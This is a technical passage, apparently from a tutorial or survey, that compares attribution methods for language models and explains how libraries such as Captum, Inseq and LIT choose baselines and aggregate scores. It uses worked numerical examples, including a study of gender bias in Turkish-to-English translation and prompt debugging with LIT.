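Sarti and colleagues then asked whether Inseq's measurements correlated with US labour statistics. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the first column below, they compared the scores for the model's own translation with how far each occupation is from an even split between men and women. For the second, they compared the "he" and "she" translations of each sentence and correlated the difference with the percentage of women in the occupation. Asterisks mark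 the correlations they report as statistically significant.

| Measure for the English pronoun | Own translation, gender imbalance | "He" compared with "she", share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Gradient score of "o" | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Gradient score of the occupation | 0.25* | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients score of "o" | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients score of the occupation | 0.09 | 0.17 |
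| Input × gradient score of "o" | −0.11 | 0.22* |
| Input × gradient score of the occupation | 0.22* | −0.01 |

The strongest correlation, a τ of −0.44, comes from the difference in probability, which anyone can compute from the model's output without an attribution method. The model's preference for "he" tends to be smaller for occupations in which more women work. If there are no ties, 72% of all pairs of occupations follow this pattern.

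By contrast, the score of the occupation word had essentially no correlation with the share of women for two of the three methods, although this word is the only part of the sentence that changes. This may be because the study attributed the "she" and "he" translations separately, applied Inseq's default steps of taking lengths and rescaling, and only then subtracted one set of scores from the other, instead of using contrast_prob_diff.

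Taking the gradients' lengths before subtracting loses the direction of each word's effect, as it does when scores are added across generation steps. If an occupation word has a gradient of (2, 0) for "he" and (−2, 0) for "she", subtracting the lengths gives zero, but the contrastive gradient, (4, 0), has a length of 4.

This cancellation would be complete if "he" and "she" were the only possible pronouns, because their probabilities would add up to 1 and anything that raised one would lower the other by the same amount. With plain probability as the target, which is Inseq's default, every word would have the same rescaled score for both pronouns, however biased the model was. In practice, other tokens take some of the probability, so the differences aren't exactly zero. For "teknisyen" (technician), "he" was more likely than "she" by 0.46. The occupation's share of the score was 0.184 lower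 for "he", but this doesn't mean that "teknisyen" favoured "she".

Sarti and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the library, not a definitive analysis of bias. A better test of the occupation's role would use the log-probability version of contrast_prob_diff, keep the signs, and correlate the occupation's score with the share of women. Replacing the occupation with a neutral word such as "kişi" (person) and measuring the change in the log ratio of "he" to "she" would be a useful check because it doesn't rely on gradients.

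## Choosing an attribution method and a baseline

Most attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, much as contrastive attribution compares the output with a foil. A word that scores highly against one baseline can score zero against another. In the formulas below, $f$ is the attribution target, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. A feature $x_i$ can be a number in an embedding, a token or a longer passage.

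### Gradients and integrated gradients

The plain gradient, which Captum and Inseq call saliency, scores a feature by $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Input × gradient multiplies this derivative by the feature's value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass gives either score for all tokens at once. If $f$ were linear, a feature's input × gradient would equal the drop in output when that feature is set to zero.

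Neural networks aren't linear, and both methods can fail on them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and staying flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ a score of zero, although $x$ caused the whole rise. The same can happen to a word that has already made the model certain of the next token.

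Gradients in deep networks also tend to be noisy. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) gives this as the reason input × gradient has low faithfulness on large transformers.

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

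In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning.

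Completeness can also be used to check the calculation. Software can evaluate the gradient only at a limited number of points, so the total is approximate. With 10 equally spaced points the example's score is 0.8, and with 100 points it is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with the change in output and adding points if the two differ.

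In their study of Turkish pronouns, Sarti and colleagues required a gap below 0.05. If this is an absolute gap, the limit is 5% of the change in output when the output changes by 1, but 50% when it changes by 0.1. The check requires the raw, signed scores, because Inseq's default display makes each step's scores add up to 1 however poor the approximation is.

Completeness holds for any baseline, so a result can pass this check even if the baseline is bad. Some proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method that meets certain sets of reasonable requirements, such as giving equal scores to two features with identical roles. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

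*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result by Bilodeau and colleagues. If a method is complete, and its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores, it can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to small changes to the actual input. In the flat example, the score of 1 correctly describes the move from 0 to 2, but a small change to $x$ at 2 doesn't change the output.

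Captum's gradient-based class for language models accepts integrated gradients, input × gradient and GradientSHAP, which takes gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. Inseq has all of these, plus plain gradients and two variants of integrated gradients. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight line between the baseline and the input with a path that stays close to the embeddings of real words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from its baseline and leaves the other words unchanged.

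### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and the baseline, then replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs, much as DeltaTrace does. In the flat example the slope is 0.5, so DeepLIFT gives the correct score of 1. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

But DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a developer wrote the network, not only on what the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two equivalent networks. In a simplified version, these two functions have the same output whenever $x_2$ isn't negative:

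$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the function on the left, but 2 and −1 for the one on the right. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The difference between the methods matters most when comparing scores across models with different designs.

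Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same weakness. As it divides the output score backwards through the network, the total at each layer stays the same. For an ordinary linear layer, the division follows the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, meaning its share of the output score, $w_{ji} x_i$ is what input $i$ contributes to that neuron, and $z_j$ is the neuron's total. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. If they contribute 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1 and they receive 120 and −116. The small number ε limits such large scores, but some of the relevance is lost. With ε at 0.1, the scores fall to 60 and −58, which add up to only half of the neuron's relevance.

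The standard LRP rules handle some transformer operations poorly, such as the softmax inside attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions of LRP also left out the feed-forward blocks, the layers between the attention layers. This omission is serious if, as Achtibat and colleagues say, language models store factual knowledge in those blocks.

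AttnLRP, their version, adds rules for these operations. An activation function that turns one number into another passes on all its relevance unchanged. For softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

Suppose a softmax has inputs 2, 1 and 0, and all the relevance, a total of 1, is on its first output. AttnLRP then assigns the inputs 0.670, −0.245 and 0, which add up to 0.425. The remaining 0.575 goes to a hidden bias term, because softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP's scores therefore don't have to add up to the output score, which makes them harder to check than scores from integrated gradients.

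AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass and also scores the neurons inside the network. LXT implements it for Llama and other models. Captum's *API Reference* lists general versions of DeepLIFT and LRP, but Captum's language model classes accept neither. Inseq has DeepLIFT but not LRP.

### Changing parts of the input

Feature ablation replaces one feature with its baseline and records how far the output falls. Let $x_S$ be the input with the features in the set $S$ left as they are and all others replaced by their baselines, and let $D$ be the set of all features. Miglani and colleagues define the score as

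$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{D \setminus \{i\}})$$

The result is easy to verify, because every score is the difference between two outputs that anyone can reproduce by editing the prompt.

Ablation fails when either of two features alone is enough to produce the same output. Captum's example is a model that predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. Suppose the probability of golf is 0.8 if either fact is present and 0.2 if neither is. For a lawyer in Palm Coast, removing one fact leaves the probability at 0.8, so both facts score zero. If the probability were 0.8 only when both facts were present, and 0.2 otherwise, each would score 0.6, for a total of 1.2, although the two facts together raise the probability by only 0.6.

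Shapley values divide the change properly in both cases. They start from the baseline, add the features one by one and record how much each addition changes the output, then average over every possible order. In the golf example, whichever fact comes first gets 0.6 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.3. With $n$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big[ f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S) \Big]$$

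Calculating Shapley values exactly takes $2^n$ model runs for $n$ features. Shapley value sampling uses a random selection of feature orders, with about $n$ runs for each. The estimate is right on average, but repeating the sampling gives slightly different scores, so features with similar scores can swap ranks.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. On the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

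LIME takes many random combinations of features, runs the model on each and fits a simple model to the results. If the simple model is linear, LIME finds the scores $\phi_i$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S) \Big[ f(x_S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big]^2$$

often with a penalty that favours small scores. The weight $\pi(S)$ sets how much each combination counts. Users choose the weights, the penalty and the way of sampling combinations, and all three choices can change the scores. LIME can also miss an important feature if none of its samples leave a flat region like the one in the earlier example.

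Kernel SHAP is LIME with settings that make the scores approximate Shapley values. Its weights are

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|} \, |S| \, (n - |S|)}$$

With five features, a combination that keeps one or four has a weight of 0.2, and a combination that keeps two or three has a weight of 0.067. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete input and the complete baseline, so the fitted model must match both.

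Captum's versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP for language models score only the whole answer. Inseq attributes each generation step separately, so its version of LIME can score individual output tokens. Inseq also has ablation, under the name occlusion, but not Shapley values or Kernel SHAP.

### Attention weights and value zeroing

Attention weights are numbers that the model computes anyway. In each attention layer, every position gives weights to the positions it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average a set of vectors called values:

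$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

$Q$ and $K$ are vectors that determine how strongly positions match, $d$ is their length, $V$ holds the values and $O$ is the result. By default, Inseq's attention method averages the weights from the last layer's heads, which are parallel units that each compute their own weights. Users can choose other heads and layers.

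The main problem with attention weights is that they don't depend on which token the user wants to explain. After "Can you stop the dog from", they are the same for "barking" and "crying", so they can't show why the model assigned a higher probability to one than the other. They also can't be negative, and they don't reflect the computation in the feed-forward blocks.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution even within the attention layer. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4.

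Value zeroing takes the value vectors into account. It sets token $j$'s value vector to zero, recomputes the representation $h_i$ at each position $i$ and measures how different it is:

$$C_{ij} = \text{dissimilarity}\big(h_i, \; h_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

Value zeroing leaves the token in the text, so it doesn't need a replacement word. According to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq lets users restrict the zeroing to particular heads and layers. The scores show how information moves between positions inside the network, but a large change in a representation may have little effect on the next token. Like attention weights, the scores can't show whether a word made the next token more or less likely.

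### Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed for generative models, needs only the model's output probabilities. It explains one output token at a time:

1. Give every input token a random starting score.
2. Choose 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa, a smaller language model, predicts for those positions.
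3. Measure $\Delta p$, the fall in the output token's probability.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower all the others by $\log \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the output token is still among the model's three most likely candidates, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A softmax then makes the scores positive and makes them sum to 1. If the probability falls by 0.4, for instance, each replaced token gains 0.85 and every other token loses 0.85. A single round can't show which of the replaced tokens mattered, but over many rounds an important token should gain more often than it loses.

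The stopping rule is a weakness when the output token is easy to predict. The published algorithm checks this rule before the first update, so if the model would still predict the token after losing a random 70% of its input, the method returns the random starting scores. Repeating the attribution with different random seeds would reveal this. A difficult token may need many rounds, and an Inseq example sets the limit at 3,000 steps.

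### The methods compared

| Method | Computation for one attribution target | Access it needs | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input × gradient | 1 backward pass | Weights | Captum, Inseq |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | Weights | Captum, Inseq |
| DeepLIFT | 1 backward pass, plus a run on the baseline | Weights | Captum's general methods, Inseq |
| LRP, including AttnLRP | About 1 backward pass | Weights | Captum's general methods (LRP), LXT (AttnLRP) |
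| Feature ablation | $n + 1$ forward passes | Output probabilities | Captum, Inseq |
| Shapley value sampling | About $n$ forward passes per sampled order | Output probabilities | Captum |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | 1 forward pass per sampled combination | Output probabilities | Captum (no scores per output token), Inseq (LIME only) |
| Attention weights | Nothing beyond the normal run | Attention weights | Inseq |
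| Value zeroing | Altered calculations for each token | Internal representations | Inseq |
| ReAGent | 2 forward passes per round, plus RoBERTa | Output probabilities | Inseq |

For a handful of meaningful features, Shapley values are usually the best choice, because they handle features that duplicate or depend on each other and can still be calculated exactly. For inputs with hundreds of tokens, when the model's weights are available, integrated gradients is easier to check than the other gradient-based methods, and AttnLRP is much faster. Attention weights are hard to recommend for explaining a particular word.

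### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. They observe that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents the limit of unimportance. In the baseline for their translation model, they kept the markers for the start and end of the text and set every other embedding to zero.

No real token has an embedding of zeros, so the model may behave oddly when it receives one. A zero embedding also removes a word's identity but not its position, so the model still receives a prompt of the same length.

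They also suggest checking that the baseline's output is close to zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. This advice suits a probability but not a log probability, because a log probability near zero means near certainty. A token with a probability of one in 50,000 has a log probability of −10.8. With a log-probability target, the scores account for the rise from the baseline's log probability, so it makes sense to report the baseline's value with them.

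The baseline can also be a special token, such as the unknown-word token that Inseq's occlusion method uses by default. GPT-2's tokenizer uses the same token for unknown words and for the end of a text, and Captum's tutorial uses Llama 2's end-of-text token for padding. A model may have learned that text before an end-of-text token belongs to a different document. Replacing a word with that token could then weaken the influence of everything before it, and the method would wrongly attribute this effect to the replaced word.

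Deleting the word avoids the strange token but can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Captum's prompt templates delete the word by default, because they use an empty string as the baseline. Without "Dave", the prompt begins "lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", so the score for the name includes the effect of the missing subject on the model's output.

A plausible substitute keeps the sentence natural and makes the score more specific, much as a foil does for the output. With "Seattle" as the baseline, the score for "Palm Coast" measures the effect of living there rather than in Seattle. With "Miami" as the baseline, the score might be close to zero. Gradient-based methods can also use a substitute, by subtracting its embedding from that of the original, but the two prompts must then line up token by token, which is awkward if "Palm Coast" has three tokens and "Seattle" has one.

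If no single substitute stands out, users can average over several. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that, with randomly chosen baselines, the scores of integrated gradients add up to the output minus the average baseline output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \operatorname{mean} f(x')$$

Suppose the log probability of "golf" is −1 for Palm Coast, −2 for Seattle and −1.2 for Boston. Palm Coast then scores 1 against Seattle, 0.2 against Boston and 0.6 against an equal mixture of the two. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average, so it's useful to look at a few individual baselines as well.

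### Grouping parts of the prompt

Removing one token at a time often produces text that no one would write. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", so deleting "m" turns "Dave lives in Palm Coast" into "Dave lives in Pal Coast". The model's response to the misspelt name is weak evidence of how it uses the correct one.

Captum's templates solve part of this problem, and its mask setting groups blanks that belong together. The following code adapts Captum's tutorial:

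```python
from captum.attr import (
    LLMAttribution, ProductBaselines, ShapleyValues, TextTemplateInput
)

baselines = ProductBaselines({
    ("name", "pronoun"): [("Sarah", "Her"), ("John", "His")],
    ("city", "state"): [("Seattle", "WA"), ("Boston", "MA")],
    "job": ["doctor", "engineer", "teacher", "plumber"],
})

inp = TextTemplateInput(
    "{name} lives in {city}, {state} and is a {job}. "
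    "{pronoun} personal interests include",
    values={"name": "Dave", "pronoun": "His", "job": "lawyer",
            "city": "Palm Coast", "state": "FL"},
    mask={"name": 0, "pronoun": 0, "job": 1, "city": 2, "state": 2},
    baselines=baselines,
)

method = LLMAttribution(ShapleyValues(model), tokenizer)
result = method.attribute(
    inp,
    target="playing golf, hiking, and cooking.",
    skip_tokens=[1],  # Llama 2's start marker
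    num_trials=20,
)
```

Because the entries in `baselines` are paired, Captum never draws Boston with Washington State. The mask makes Captum replace the city and state together, so it never combines Palm Coast with Massachusetts. The mask also reduces five features to three, so exact Shapley values need 8 combinations instead of 32.

The num_trials setting controls how many times Captum repeats the calculation with different draws before averaging the scores. Captum's tutorial uses only three trials, although its lists of substitutes allow 40 combinations. It is safer to increase the number of trials until the scores settle. The lists also need proofreading, since the tutorial pairs "Sarah" with a lowercase "her" that then starts a sentence.

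A group gets only one score, so the user can't tell whether the city or the state mattered. This loss of detail is usually acceptable, because separate scores would depend partly on impossible addresses.

### Dave's interests

Captum's example has appeared with two easily confused baselines. Its tutorial compares Dave only with Sarah, the doctor in Seattle. Feature ablation then shows that Palm Coast makes the model more likely to mention golf and less likely to mention hiking than Seattle does.

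Miglani and colleagues computed their published scores using Shapley value sampling with multiple substitutes. The name is Sarah or John (with a matching pronoun), the city is Seattle or Boston, the state is Washington or Massachusetts, and the occupation is doctor, engineer, teacher, technician or plumber. The scores are changes in log probability, which, according to the paper, is Captum's target when the user supplies the answer.

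| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| *Total* | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 |

The totals, which aren't in the paper, compare Dave with the average substitute person. This average is geometric because the method averages log probabilities. Golfing is about 23 times as likely for Dave, since $e^{3.13}$ is about 23. Hiking is 17% as likely and cooking 27%.

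The score of 0.76 for "lawyer" means that this word made golfing about 2.1 times as likely as the five other occupations did on average. If the model associates golf with well-paid professions in general, "lawyer" could score near zero with "doctor" as the only baseline and well above 0.76 with "plumber" as the only baseline.

Miglani and colleagues point out that "Dave" and "His" both favour golfing and count against cooking, which may reflect a gender bias. The baseline probably makes this effect look smaller than it is, because half of the substitute pairs are "John" and "His", which leave the pronoun unchanged. The scores for "His" may therefore be only about half of what a comparison with "Her" would give.

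The scores for the city and state are less reliable because the code draws the two independently instead of grouping them. Some prompts therefore place Boston in Washington State or Dave's own city in Massachusetts. The code also has "Palm Beach" where the text and table have "Palm Coast".

Captum also scored the interests as parts of one fixed answer, so the scores for "hiking" depend on "playing golf" coming before it. They don't show how likely the model would be to write "hiking" if the list had started with something else.

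### Four examples that made the answer less likely

In Miglani and colleagues' film-review test, where all four worked examples had negative scores, the baseline for each example is an empty string. Each score corresponds to a factor by which the example multiplied the probability of the answer:

| Worked example | Label | Shapley value | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was ok, the actors weren't great" | Negative | −0.0413 | 0.96 |
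| "I loved it, it was an amazing story!" | Positive | −0.2751 | 0.76 |
| "Total waste of time!!" | Negative | −0.2085 | 0.81 |
| "Won't recommend" | Negative | −0.0399 | 0.96 |
| *Together* | | −0.5648 | 0.57 |

The factors are correct only if the target is the log probability. This can't be confirmed from the numbers alone, because a probability could also fall by 0.5648, for instance from 0.95 to 0.39. But the published code doesn't change the target, and Captum uses log probability by default, at least in a later version of its source code than the one in the paper. The earlier estimate of 57% therefore holds. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the answer's probability was at most 0.57 once the examples were in the prompt.

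The code doesn't specify the answer either, so Captum explains whatever the model generated. If the model generated "Positive" followed by an end marker or a further remark, the 57% applies to the whole output.

The code also complicates attribution by including the introductory line, which explains what the examples are, only when the prompt contains at least one example. The Shapley calculation therefore credits the line's effect to whichever example is added first. Each of the four examples is first in a quarter of the orders, so each receives a quarter of the effect.

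If the introductory line alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, each example's score would be 0.04 lower. That would account for nearly all of the effect of "Won't recommend" and the review with the weak actors. The other two examples, including the only one with the correct label, would still have clearly negative scores.

Replacing each example with another review that has the same label, instead of deleting it, would keep the introductory line in every prompt. The scores would then show whether these particular reviews hurt the model's performance, but not whether the model would do better with no examples.

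## Turning raw scores into scores for words and passages

Gradient-based methods score every number in an embedding, so each token in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 scores. The software reduces these to one score per token and then often combines the token scores into scores for words or sentences. The rule it uses at either stage can change which word ranks first.

### From embedding dimensions to tokens

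Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, and that a method gives token A the scores 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1 and token B the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% and 67% |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.13 | 33% and 67% |
| L1 norm (sum of the absolute values) | 1.20 | 0.40 | 75% and 25% |
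| L2 norm (square root of the sum of the squares) | 0.79 | 0.24 | 76% and 24% |

B is twice as important as A according to the sum, but A is about three times as important as B according to either norm.

If these are integrated gradients scores, the six add up to 0.6, the change in output between the baseline and the input. The signed sums divide this change between the tokens, 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The mean keeps the signs and the ranking, but its total is too small by a factor equal to the number of embedding dimensions. The norms discard the signs and so lose completeness, since their totals of 1.60 and 1.03 don't correspond to any change in the output.

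Much of A's score cancels out in the sum. Users usually want this, because replacing a word changes all the numbers in its embedding at once, and only the net effect reaches the output.

The best rule for combining the scores within an embedding depends on the method. For a plain gradient, the L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the target can change as the embedding moves. The sum is the rate of change when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, which is an arbitrary direction. Input × gradient and integrated gradients multiply each derivative by a distance, so their scores are contributions, and it makes sense to add them.

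The norm of these contributions also depends on the axes used to describe the embedding. If the embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1, with a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Both products are then 0, so the sum is still 0 but the norm falls to 0.

### What the libraries do by default

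| Library and method | Score for each token | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, gradient-based class for language models | Signed sum | None |
| Inseq, gradient-based methods | L2 norm | Scores at each step sum to 1 |
| Ecco, input × gradient | L2 norm | Percentages |
| LIT, gradient norm | L2 norm | None in the published sample code |
| LIT, gradient · input | Signed sum | Not specified |

Captum's developers justify the sum in a code comment, noting that the integrated gradients author uses it. Alammar says Ecco takes the norm because Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020 that it worked better than other rules. Their tests used text classifiers, so the results are indirect evidence about generated text.

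Before version 0.3.3, Inseq also took a signed sum of each token's scores, then divided the sums by the norm of all the scores at that step. With an L2 norm, tokens A and B would have scored 0.45 and 0.89. Since version 0.3.3, they score 0.76 and 0.24, and every score is positive, even with integrated gradients.

The release notes on Ecosyste.ms give two reasons for the change. One is that the L2 norm did well in a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues, who planted known shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. The other is that positive scores with a fixed total make each input's contribution easier to understand. These scores are easier to read, but they no longer show whether a word supported the output or counted against it. For integrated gradients, the benefit doesn't justify losing the sign, because the signed scores already have a fixed and meaningful total.

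A comment in Inseq's published code still describes the old sum as the default, so the release notes are the better guide. Users who want signed scores have to request a sum and also turn off the rescaling:

```python
signed = out[0].aggregate("sum", normalize=False)
```

Inseq applies its default rule when it displays results or exports them to pandas, not when it saves them. A saved file can therefore keep the score for every embedding dimension, and the user can try another rule later without repeating the attribution. These files can be very large. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would produce about 480 million scores with the smallest GPT-2. The pandas export is much smaller but contains only positive, rescaled scores unless the user passes the same two settings.

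LIT's sample code, which Tenney and colleagues published with their paper on Sequence Salience, takes the gradient of the loss, which for each output token is the negative log probability. The sign doesn't affect the gradient's norm, but anyone who adapts the code to compute gradient · input has to reverse the sign, or words that made the output more likely will have negative scores.

### From tokens to words

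The libraries also use different rules to score a word that the tokenizer has split. In an example in Inseq's code, three pieces have scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. By default, Inseq keeps the score with the largest absolute value, −0.7. Adding the scores, as LIT does, gives −0.3, and averaging them gives −0.1. In their study of Turkish occupations, Sarti and colleagues used the score of the first token for terms such as "bilim insanı" (scientist). In the Inseq example, that rule would give 0.3, so the word would appear to support the output.

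Adding signed scores is the only one of these rules that keeps the total unchanged. Adding norms is riskier because every piece raises the word's score. Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces than common ones, so rare words would score higher for a reason that has little to do with their influence. Inseq's rule reduces this problem but drops the smaller scores. If "_Pal" has a share of 0.10 and "m" has 0.15, "Palm" gets 0.15, and the shares at that step no longer sum to 1.

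When norms are used, the result also depends on whether they are taken before or after the token scores are added. If tokens A and B are two pieces of one word, adding their norms gives 1.03. Adding their scores dimension by dimension gives (0.8, −0.4, 0.2), which has a norm of 0.92. With signed sums, the result is 0.6 in either order.

Inseq finds the pieces of a word from the character that the tokenizer uses to mark a space. It looks for "▁" by default, which doesn't suit GPT-2. If it finds none, it logs a warning and leaves the tokens separate. The following code sets GPT-2's markers for spaces and line breaks and adds the signed scores from the previous example:

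```python
words = signed.aggregate(
    "subwords", aggregate_fn="sum", special_chars=("Ġ", "Ċ")
)
words.show(do_aggregation=False)
```

Punctuation usually has no space before it, so Inseq joins it to the preceding word. If "world" has a score of 0.05 and the comma after it has 0.30, the default rule gives "world," a score of 0.30, which belongs to the comma. The published code also does not merge the final token of a text. This is harmless if that token is an end marker, but if generation stops at a length limit, the final token may be part of a word, which then stays separate from the rest of that word.

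Inseq can merge output tokens in the same way, and must then combine the values of any recorded step functions. According to Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023), it correctly multiplies probabilities, but it also multiplies the values of `contrast_prob_diff`, which is wrong. Suppose a word's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and its foil's tokens have 0.3 and 0.5. The whole words have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.15, a difference of 0.57, but multiplying the two token differences gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Setting `aggregate_fn="sum"`, as in the code above, makes Inseq add all recorded values instead, which suits log probabilities but not probabilities.

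Captum's prompt templates make it unnecessary to merge token scores, but its gradient-based class gives scores only for individual tokens, so users have to add them up themselves. This may matter in Captum's tutorial, which identifies "lives" as the most important token in the prompt about Dave. "Palm Coast" consists of several tokens, and its combined score could be higher than the score for "lives".

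### From words to passages

LIT's Sequence Salience shows scores for words by default, but users can choose another unit or define their own segments with a regular expression (a text search pattern). A segment's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

Sums favour long passages, especially when no score can be negative. A 40-token sentence whose tokens each score 0.01 totals 0.40, twice the total of a four-token sentence whose tokens each score 0.05. Averages have the opposite bias. If one token in a 30-token sentence scores 0.30 and the rest score zero, the sentence averages 0.01, which is less than the average for a two-token heading whose tokens each score 0.02.

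Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, both because their scores are sums and because they cover a larger area of colour. They consider this a minor problem in practice because short segments, such as punctuation and common function words, don't receive high scores. But a bias towards long segments would also produce low scores for short ones. Users can quickly check for this bias by comparing a passage's share of the total score with its share of the tokens. For example, a paragraph with 40% of the score but 50% of the tokens has less influence per token than the rest of the prompt.

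Removing or replacing a whole passage as a single feature is often a better way to measure how much it mattered, because the result doesn't depend on how many tokens the passage has.

LIT treats the output differently from the input. If the user selects several output tokens, the sample code adds their losses before taking the norm of the combined gradient. The scores for an output sentence therefore generally differ from the sum of the scores for its words.

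### Debugging prompts with LIT

The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* demonstrates these controls on three prompts for Gemma, Google's family of open models. The first is the menu prompt whose worked example wrongly recommended onion soup. This example had the highest paragraph score, and its "Analysis" line stood out in the sentence scores. After the developer corrected the recommendation on the line below it, the model gave suitable advice about the quiche.

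The highlighted line has ten words, while the "Analysis" lines of the other two examples have eight and six, so its length may account for part of its score. Length can't explain the whole ranking, though, because the instruction at the top of the prompt scored higher with only seven words.

The second case adds two principles to the same prompt, one to give a brief analysis and one to be clear about dietary restrictions. The model then described the quiche as unsuitable. In the version that Tenney and colleagues describe, the principle about dietary restrictions and the model's analysis had equally high scores for this recommendation. That principle also has 18 words, twice as many as the other.

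The tutorial next moves the principles from before the worked examples to after them. The scores become more spread out, but the recommendation means much the same and is even shorter, in line with the first principle. The tutorial suggests that the later position might work better if this pattern held across many examples. Judged by the scores alone, the earlier position would have looked better here.

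The third case is a school maths problem about a snack stall, whose last step is to subtract 105 from 1,000. Gemma answered 995 instead of 895, and the scores were spread almost evenly over the earlier results. The developer suspected that calculator annotations in the prompt, such as "<<50*3=150>>", were a distraction. Removing them concentrated the scores on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. A larger Gemma model had a similar heat map and also answered incorrectly.

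Correcting the menu prompt changed the model's answer but left the heat map largely the same, while editing the maths prompt changed the heat map without correcting the answer. This fits Tenney and colleagues' view that such scores are useful hints about where to look but mostly don't predict how the model will behave. LIT helps because it reruns the model after every edit, so users can test the hints directly.

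### Comparing generation steps

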